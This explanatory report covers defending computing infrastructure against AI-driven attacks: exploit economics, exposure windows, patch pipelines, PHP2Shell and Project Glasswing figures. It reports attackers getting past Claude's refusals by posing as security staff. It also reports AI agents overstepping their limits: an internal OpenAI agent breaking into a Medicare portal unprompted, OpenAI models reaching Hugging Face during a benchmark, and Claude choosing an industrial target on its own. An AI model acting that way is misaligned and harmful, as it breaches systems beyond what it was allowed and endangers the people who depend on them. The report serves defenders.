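# Hardening computing infrastructure against AI-driven cyberattacks

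## Computing infrastructure, intrusion and what AI has changed

Computing infrastructure is the hardware and software that other services run on: operating systems, cloud platforms, networks, data centres, and the open-source code (published code that anyone may use and change) that these depend on. It is critical when its failure would cause something essential to fail too. Switzerland counts suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecommunications as critical, according to *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News. Hardening means changing a system before an attack so that intrusion is harder or does less damage. Defenders have long done this against human attackers. AI systems can now find software flaws and carry out much of an intrusion themselves, so it matters which hardening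 measures still work, and on how many machines.

Much of the risk lies in a few components that many organisations share. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI developer Anthropic. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, an open-source library for encoding and decoding it. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs inside virtual machines, simulated computers that let many customers share one physical machine. Software called a hypervisor runs these virtual machines and keeps them apart. A flaw in either component is therefore present in thousands of places at once.

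Failures spread the same way, whether or not an attacker causes them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis, describes the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, which many businesses use to connect their software to AI models. At several companies, AI coding assistants with permission to install software downloaded the tampered version on their own. Shared software also helps defenders, since one repair to a common library can protect everyone who uses it, but only once they install it.

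### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a hospital group's patients book appointments through a website. An attacker could break in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. This requires an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control, and many vulnerabilities never get one. If the maker of the booking software has released a patch (a software change that repairs the vulnerability) and the hospital has installed it, the attacker can no longer get in this way. A flaw that attackers use before the maker has released a fix is called a zero-day. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw at all.

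Controlling the booking website gives the intruder little, because the program behind it normally runs with few rights. The intruder therefore looks for a way to gain more, ideally an administrator's. The next stage is lateral movement, in which the intruder moves from the first compromised machine to others, usually by using credentials (passwords, keys and digital certificates) found on one machine to get into the next. In the last stage, the effect, the intruder copies patient records, encrypts them for ransom, or reaches the operational technology. These are the computers that control physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing, or in this case the hospital's ventilation. Real intrusions skip stages and return to earlier ones, but most of the harm comes late in the sequence, so a defender has several places to stop the intrusion before then.

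### What hardening leaves out

Hardening is one part of defence, alongside detection and response. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) treated the three separately in an alert of 1 December 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. Hardening covers the alert's advice on reducing exposure, which is to take machines off the public internet, install patches promptly, give each account the fewest permissions it can work with and divide the network. Detection means noticing an intrusion under way, for example from bursts of activity too fast for a person. Response means containing the intrusion, with staff whom the organisation has authorised in advance to act. Detection and response start after the attacker has begun, and they lose value as attacks get faster.

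Another defence is to restrict the AI models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Carlini and colleagues tested, first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests and ban accounts that misuse them. These measures give defenders more time, but defenders do not control them, and attackers can often get around them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

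Withdrawing the attack software has not worked well either. ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing an organisation's defences by attacking them, came out in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The code-hosting site GitHub carried it until 8 October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. The removal did little to slow copying of the tool, though the count does not measure attackers, because some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

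### Cheaper, faster, wider, and open to novices

An attacker who is after money has a reason to try when

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what success is worth and *c* is the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm's records would fetch $5,000 and one attempt in a thousand works. The expected gain is $5. At $500 of skilled labour per attempt nobody bothers, and at $2 of computing the firm is a target. A fall in *c* therefore does more than help existing attackers. It removes a protection that small and obscure organisations had without doing anything to earn it. (Spies value things differently, but they also have budgets.)

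Carlini and colleagues report what it cost to search for flaws with Mythos Preview. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several flaws, including a 16-year-old one that years of automated testing and human review had missed.

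Earlier models could already find some flaws, and the larger change was in turning them into exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then repaired. In several hundred attempts to write exploits for the unrepaired version, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. In a second test, the researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst result on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these tasks; the ability came with general improvement in coding and reasoning.

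Finding and exploiting flaws also took less skill. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on a machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

The researchers gave the model source code and an isolated machine to experiment on, with no defenders watching, which is much easier than breaking into a running company. Tests on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, come closer to a real intrusion. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a hypervisor but could not produce a functional exploit for it. These results date from April 2026, and newer models have followed. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to a test in which OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, gained access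 to Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. The models were supposed to be completing a benchmark of cyber capability. By December the NCSC was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress at the frontier had changed the risk for every organisation.

### Recorded intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it judges to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people picked the targets and got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Claude then mapped networks, found vulnerabilities,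 wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved laterally and sorted the stolen data. It stopped for human approval before active exploitation, before using stolen credentials to move further, and before the final removal of data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic estimates, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded, and the company has not published an exact number or the victims' names. Claude also hallucinated, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. This was a 2025 model, and later models may make fewer such errors, so hallucination is not a reliable defence.

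The attacker in the Monterrey case was less impressive, which is partly why the case is worrying. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help compromise several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them AI-written attack scripts, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. The attacker, already inside the utility's office network, told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server linking that network to the operational technology, identified it as a valuable target without being told to look for one, and ran a large automated password-guessing attack against it. The attack failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence of a breach on the industrial side.

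In the Monterrey attack, the human chose the goal and provided the initial access, but showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems. Claude supplied that knowledge and wrote a 17,000-line attack program from publicly known techniques, revising it as parts failed. GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Dragos concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the speed it documents supports it. The link to the industrial systems was identified within hours of access to the office network.

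Nobody intended the third intrusion. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending for OpenAI staff, at their request. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Without an account or password, the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

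People had little involvement in this intrusion until long afterwards. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the government on 10 September. The responsible agency took five more days to confirm that the vulnerability existed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators were still checking whether the breach extended further into the agency's network when the prime minister made it public on 24 September. Information Age describes the agent only as internal, and OpenAI's notification gave only an outline of the flaw. The incident shows defenders that a capable agent can now break into a system without anyone directing it to.

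Cases have risen quickly since the autumn, and no one has a full count. Many involve what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs such as ARTEX. An operator sets a goal, and a language model plans the steps, runs the tools and reads the results, against many targets at once. Microsoft said in October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in an attack that reached customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier, through the identities of ConnectWise's own applications. The group's agents tried to sign in to the environments of more than 2,250 cloud customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike described another October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, in which the attackers planted malware at nine. In Switzerland, four of five confirmed attacks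 by AI agents succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, without major disruption.

None of these figures gives a success rate. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. According to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), CISA described "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators without separating attempts from break-ins, and its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, also without a count, and noted that people still direct the campaigns.

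CISA and the NCSC agree that the frameworks they have seen exploit old weaknesses, such as missing authentication, credentials left in published code and unpatched software. Attackers are already exploiting known weaknesses at high volume, and models like Mythos Preview can cheaply find previously unknown ones. Fixing the known weaknesses is useful now, but may still leave an organisation open to attacks that exploit new ones.

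### Three ways to answer

Defenders can repair vulnerabilities sooner, which gives attackers less time to use each one. Software makers can also leave fewer vulnerabilities to find. Memory safety, which restricts a program to the memory it is allowed to use, rules out one large family of flaws. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can in principle rule out more. The third approach is to limit what an attacker gains from each vulnerability. Isolation, an enforced limit on what one component can read, change or contact in another, keeps an intruder near the point of entry, and tight control of credentials leaves fewer for the intruder to steal there. In the inequality above, faster repair and fewer flaws lower *p*, while isolation mostly lowers *V*.

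People who work on these methods disagree about where to put the effort. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs, because they need to find every bug while an attacker needs only one good one. Galois works on formal verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the asymmetry is real wherever a single flaw gives an attacker full access. It is weaker where an intruder has to get through several barriers in turn. In Monterrey, the attacker already controlled the office network but did not get into the water controls, which according to Dragos were behind a login page with a single password.

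## How long a vulnerability stays open to attack

Faster repair protects a machine only if the patch gets there before an attacker does. The exposure window measures this. It is the time during which an attacker can attack a given machine through a given vulnerability, so every machine has its own window for every flaw. The hospital's booking server may have closed one last night while an identical server in another building stays open until spring. For a single machine,

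*W* = *C* − *O*,

where *O* is the moment the window opens and *C* the moment it closes. It opens once the machine is running the flawed code and some attacker has a working exploit for it. It closes when somebody installs the patch, removes the software or takes the machine out of reach. If the patch goes in before any attacker has an exploit, *W* is zero. Defenders almost never know *O*, because attackers keep their exploits to themselves. Most published figures therefore start the clock at disclosure or at the release of the patch, and leave out whatever happened earlier.

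### Five intervals

The time between when a flaw is written and when it is repaired on a given machine has five parts: discovery, confirmation, patching, release and installation. Discovery lasts until someone who will report the flaw finds it, which took 27 years for the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. During confirmation, the software's maker checks that the report is right. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, gives no verdict on a report until a person has read it and tried to reproduce the flaw. The maker then writes a patch, which must repair the flaw without breaking something else. Release lasts from when the patch is finished until users can get it, and makers often wait for an agreed date so that hosting companies and distributors can prepare.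 Installation is the last part and the only one that differs from machine to machine.

AI has shortened discovery more than any other stage, but it has also increased the work of confirming reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs (entries in the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities) and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Writing and installing patches still depend heavily on people, who are scarce.

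### What attackers learn from a patch

A patch has to be public to be useful, so attackers can read it too. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw that the patch fixes. This is harder for closed software, where only the compiled program is available, but attackers have done it for years. Once they find the flaw, they know it exists on every unpatched machine, though they still have to build an exploit.

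IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) points out that attackers automated this work long before language models, and that AI shortens the time it takes. In a case from February, an AI research agent called Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers inferred from the pattern of attacks that it was "possible" that attackers now find it more efficient to have AI analyse patches than to look for new flaws. More direct evidence came in November, when Google reported that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real intrusions, according to Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously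 Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

Software makers cannot solve the problem by withholding patches, because other people are running similar models on the same code and will find the same flaws. Releasing a patch without saying what it fixes doesn't solve it either, because administrators would not know to install it quickly, and attackers would still compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

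### The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

Two PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, went through all five intervals in public view. Both arise when an error interrupts a web request at a bad moment and leaves the server's memory corrupted. Under the right conditions, an attacker without an account can then run code on the server. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) summarises findings from the security company Wiz, which says the flawed code was more than a decade old.

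People discovered the more serious problem twice. In 2024 a developer working for The PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of it while fixing an issue from an outside audit. Nobody could see a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each one broke compatibility, gave attackers a new way to knock servers offline or required changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

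On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. Wiz followed with its own report on 24 August. Wiz argued that AI had been decisive in building the exploit, since one researcher had done in a week what would once have taken an expert team months. Although the foundation now gave the repair top priority, it still took 71 days to reach users.

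The PHP team had planned to release the patch on 22 October, but the two CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on the 20th. The team brought the release forward to 13:40 UTC on the 21st, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), which cites the EU's cybersecurity agency for the time. Someone may already have known about the flaws, since Amazon had recorded an attempted exploit on 17 October, though it could not tell whether the attempt would have worked against real systems (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

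People running servers spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many copies of PHP are inside other companies' products, whose owners may not know about them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Taking a service offline ends its exposure immediately but makes it unavailable in the meantime. Owners of PHP 8.1 or older had no regular update to install, though the PHP team published minimal source-code fixes for three old versions.

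Large-scale damage was slow to appear. On release day, the security firm watchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws, while Huntress, another security firm, had seen none among its partners by mid-morning in New York. Two days later, the operators of a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) had joined in, but nobody had yet confirmed a successful compromise, according to *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026). Exploitation has since been confirmed, but mass attacks have not appeared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

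Administrators who patched on the first day still had more patching to do. Another PHP flaw became public on 23 October, and nearly four weeks later PHP was still preparing the updates expected to fix it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November PHP released patches for seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

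### Existing, disclosed, exploitable, exploited

Warnings about a flood of vulnerabilities often confuse four quantities: the flaws that exist, those that have been disclosed, those that attackers could exploit, and those that they do exploit. Nobody knows how many flaws exist, or whether the people and models searching will ever run out of them. CVE numbers count the disclosed flaws. No register counts the exploitable ones, because proving that a flaw is exploitable means building the exploit, and the answer can depend on how a machine is set up. One of the PHP flaws, for example, gave an outsider control under default settings with one common web server, but on another the attack also depended on the website's own code. The US government's KEV catalogue lists flaws known to have been used in attacks, so it leaves out any used only in attacks that nobody noticed. The exploited flaws are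 not simply a subset of the disclosed ones, since attackers often use a zero-day before anyone has disclosed it.

Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software with Mythos. By midsummer, only 126 of them had become published CVEs and attackers had exploited one, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Neither the number of findings nor the number exploited is a good measure of the danger, because a finding need not be exploitable, and most of the findings have no public entry against which anyone could record an attack.

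### The counts for 2026

*The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, reports more than 70,000 CVEs disclosed by the end of September, up 105 percent from a year earlier. KEV entries rose by 37 percent, after a rise of 30 percent the year before. Because CVEs grew faster, the number of KEV entries per CVE fell by about a third.

Microsoft's monthly releases show the same gap more sharply. In *There's only so much code*, Dontje (2026) reports for Talos that Microsoft published about 100 advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. As of 20 October, about six weeks after the September release, attackers had exploited three of that month's 975, though the count may still rise.

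Attackers still exploit old flaws. About a third of the KEV entries that Rosendahl examined concern CVEs from 2025 or earlier, many of which must have had patches that people did not install. Among the 2026 CVEs on the list, 29 percent were added on the day they were published, only two percentage points more than in 2025. Rosendahl takes this as evidence against a surge of zero-days.

Some of the fall in the share of CVEs that are exploited comes from a rise in the number of CVEs recorded, because some open-source projects now assign CVE numbers automatically. Around 5,000 of the CVEs published between January and August mention the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and Google found no exploited zero-day among them. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) gives this figure in its account of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery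 and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that Google's researchers counted an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose from eight to 11 a month, with a jump to 22 in August. By subtraction, exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 to about seven a month. Most of the increase therefore came from already public flaws, where owners can shorten the exposure by installing patches.

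The study also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws allowed an attacker to run code remotely, against 26 percent of the others. Google rated 58 percent of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, against 28 percent of the others, while the share of high-risk flaws was almost the same (4 percent against 3). Google attributes the differences largely to researchers pointing their agents at critical components instead of scanning everything, so the figures do not necessarily show that AI finds worse flaws than people do. The comparison also depends on knowing which flaws AI found, and public data undercounts them.

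VulnCheck found that attackers do not favour AI-found flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Google's figure for all disclosed flaws is 0.23 percent, or one in 431. The two organisations count exploited flaws differently. VulnCheck added nearly 500 to its own list in six months, while Google counted 141 in eight months. Comparing exploitation rates across reports therefore requires checking which list each one uses.

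### How fast attackers exploit and owners patch

The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, and 71 percent of exploitation started within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck found a figure that seems to conflict with this, a median of 80 days between the publication of a CVE and its addition to the company's list, down from 120 in 2025.

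The Rapid7 and VulnCheck figures measure different things. Rapid7 tracked 43 exploited flaws, all rated high or critical, and 34 of them needed neither a login nor any action by a user. VulnCheck's list is far broader and includes flaws that attackers began exploiting late. If both of Rapid7's figures describe the same 43 flaws, the slower 29 percent account for at least two days of the three-day average, so attackers must have exploited the rest in about a day and a half or less, on average. These figures show only how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they choose. The chance that they will exploit a given newly disclosed flaw at all is small.

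Owners are slower than attackers, taking a median of 43 days to patch a critical vulnerability, according to Cisco's *A New Operating Model for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The figure is a median in Cisco's text but an average in its chart, and the difference matters for the calculation below. Cisco sells the products and services it recommends as the remedy. It contrasts the 43 days with an exploit window of "hours", which is shorter than Rapid7's average.

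### A worked example

Suppose that owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that in each period of *m* days half of the remaining machines get it. The share still unpatched *t* days after release is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the median time to patch. The table gives this share for three medians.

| Median time to patch | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 98% | 95% | 89% | 62% |
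| 7 days | 91% | 74% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | almost none |

At the 43-day median, an attacker who starts on day 3, the average Rapid7 reports, finds 95 percent of machines still open to attack. Cutting the median to a week, which would be a huge effort for most organisations, lowers that only to 74 percent. The large gain comes when organisations patch faster than attackers act. If Cisco's 43 days are an average rather than a median, the median under this model is about 30 days and 85 percent of machines are open on day 7 instead of 89 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

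A small unpatched percentage can still be a lot of machines. An organisation with 10,000 machines and a median patch time of one day has about 78 unpatched on day 7, and an intruder may need only one. The expected number falls below one after a little over 13 times the median, which is about two weeks for a one-day median and more than a year and a half for a 43-day median.

The model underestimates exposure in some ways. It starts at release, so it omits any earlier attacks, such as the possible one on 17 October. It also assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch. In 2025, 40 percent of the most-targeted vulnerabilities affected systems that their makers no longer supported, according to Cisco. If a tenth of machines can never be patched and the others follow a seven-day median, about 15 percent are still open on day 30 instead of 5 percent, and the figure never falls below 10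 percent. The model also assumes that the patch works, but PHP's did not fully work.

In other ways, the smooth curve is too pessimistic. Organisations patch in batches, and sensible ones start with internet-facing machines, so the machines most at risk may be patched well before the median. Many unpatched machines cannot be reached from outside, or run the flawed software in a configuration where the exploit does not work. The curve also does not show the difference between a company that patches overnight and one that never does.

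How quickly servers get patched is hard to measure from outside. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* scans the internet and counts a service as patched on the day it first appears with the version number of a fixed release. Distributors sometimes repair an old version without changing its number, so such a scan can count a repaired server as exposed.

### Has discovery outrun exploitation?

Patrick Garrity, who did the VulnCheck research, has so far seen more evidence of AI helping defenders strengthen software than of it helping attackers find flaws first. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says that AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities has exploded, but the matching exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked describe AI as a working part of an attack.

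One objection is that exploited flaws take time to appear on the lists. If CISA's catalogue lags about as much as VulnCheck's, more than half of the exploited flaws published after mid-July were still missing from it at the end of September. A constant lag would not distort a comparison between years if disclosures were growing steadily, but Microsoft's advisories began to climb only in June. The autumn KEV figures are therefore too early to show what attackers will do with the summer's flaws. The lag has less effect on VulnCheck's count of CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication. That count held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of the year, which supports Garrity, but those figures also end before the surge.

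The lists also miss quiet attacks, such as a spy reading an organisation's mail for a year. The security company SentinelOne warned that attackers could use the PHP flaws to take passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any code, which tools that look for malicious programs may not notice. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that frontier AI found those flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since the first working attack reached PHP in August and the first recorded attempt came in October. But the flawed code had been in use for more than ten years, and the record would look the same if an earlier attack had gone unnoticed. Quiet attacks were also missing from last year's lists, so they can explain the slow growth only if a larger share of attacks now goes unnoticed.

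The evidence so far supports Garrity and Beek on the share of flaws that attackers exploit, but Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by about 70 percent in a year. Defenders have to deal with those flaws regardless of how many harmless ones are disclosed. If attackers keep exploiting a roughly constant share of disclosed flaws, the doubling of disclosures will eventually double the number of exploited flaws. A recount in spring 2027 of how many CVEs published between June and September have been exploited would show whether this is happening.

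## Producing and installing patches at scale

The stages from report to installation form a pipeline, and the slowest stage sets its rate. If a maintainer (the person or team responsible for a piece of code) receives 30 valid reports a week and can fix only 10, the queue grows by 20 a week. After half a year it holds 520 reports, and a new one at the back waits a year. A better bug-finding tool would lengthen this queue without increasing the number of bugs fixed each week.

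Finding flaws used to be the slow stage of repairing software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May progress update on the repair programme, repairs are now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws the models find.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table follows the results through the pipeline. "Serious" means high or critical severity.

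| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Serious candidates that people have checked | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and still rated serious | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did a little. They reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. This work is slow, and nobody had yet done it for 72 percent of the candidates the model rated serious. The model was good at telling real flaws from false alarms but less good at judging their severity, since about three in ten of the real ones turned out to be less than serious. Anthropic expects nearly 3,900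 of the 6,202 candidates to be serious flaws if the unchecked ones resemble those already checked. The 90.6 percent figure doesn't cover the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated medium or low.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14 percent. Comparing the 75 patches with the 23,019 candidates, as people have done, makes the result look worse than it was, because the 75 patches cover only serious flaws and maintainers cannot patch flaws that nobody has reported to them.

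Anthropic gives three reasons for that low share. First, its policy, like the industry's custom, gives maintainers 90 days before details become public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Second, some maintainers had probably repaired flaws without announcing it, so the count missed those fixes. Third, maintainers were already overloaded with poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

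If timing and undercounting explained most of the gap, the number of patches should have risen steeply over the summer. The closest later figure is from VulnCheck, which counted 126 published CVEs from the programme by midsummer, across all severities. That seems to fit overload better, though the count would also miss silent repairs, and the 90 days had not yet ended for flaws reported in late May.

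Anthropic also reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, 3,900 flaws would take about eight weeks to patch if they were spread evenly over 1,000 projects and each project repaired its flaws one at a time. Flaws are not spread evenly, so some projects would need longer. The two-week average may also be too low, because it can normally include only flaws that have already been patched, and early on those are the quick ones. The PHP repair took 71 days even with top priority.

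In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy", complained that Anthropic would not release details, and rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic says it is holding back because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the figures, which do not quite add up. Anthropic lists 530 serious flaws already disclosed and 827 confirmed ones still waiting, for a total of 1,357. But the checkers confirmed only 1,094 as serious, and Anthropic sent maintainers another 175 unchecked, at their request, for a total of 1,269. Disagreements over severity could account for the difference of 88, because Anthropic uses the maintainers' ratings where it has them. None of this shows that the flaws are not real. The lack of data also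 weakens Schneier's claim about other models, which also requires comparing their results with those of Mythos.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing's original 50 or so, many of them suppliers of software that others depend on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It also said it was talking with third parties about reviewing and patching open-source code on a much larger scale.

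### Companies that repair their own code

Companies patch vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. A company can tell its engineers to fix something today, whereas an open-source maintainer is often a volunteer who gets the report from a stranger and has to coordinate the release with everyone who depends on the code. The 2,100 include flaws of every severity, and Anthropic sells the product, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 75. The gap is still large enough to suggest that authority over the code matters more than the quality of the model.

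Mozilla, one of the programme's partners, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Another partner, Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare runs those systems itself, so it can install its own patches, whereas most software makers have to rely on their users to install them.

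More patches mean more work for the customers who install them. The firewall vendor Palo Alto Networks put over five times its usual number of patches in a single release. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Few hospitals or water utilities could assign that many people to patching.

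### How AI writes a patch, and how to tell whether it is right

Suppose the hospital's booking program sets aside 64 bytes for a patient's name but doesn't check the length before copying it in, so a longer name overwrites the memory next to it. An AI repair system starts by reproducing the fault, say with a name of 200 letters that crashes the program. It traces the crash to the copying step, drafts a change, rebuilds the program and tries the same name again. If the program still crashes, the system uses the error to write another draft. Once the crash stops, it runs the project's existing tests. Some systems also use fuzzing, which feeds the new version thousands of random inputs to look for other ways to trigger the fault.

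A patch that stops the crash can still be wrong. One that rejects names longer than 100 letters defeats the 200-letter input and passes every test that uses ordinary names, but a name of 80 letters still overwrites memory. One that rejects names longer than 30 letters closes the hole completely and turns away patients with long names. A right patch makes the exploit fail in all its variants, passes the tests, and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged for everybody with a legitimate request. A machine can easily check one exploit and one set of tests. It can check unchanged behaviour only by comparing the old and new versions on many inputs, which never covers them all. (A formal proof can, where somebody has written down what the program should do.)

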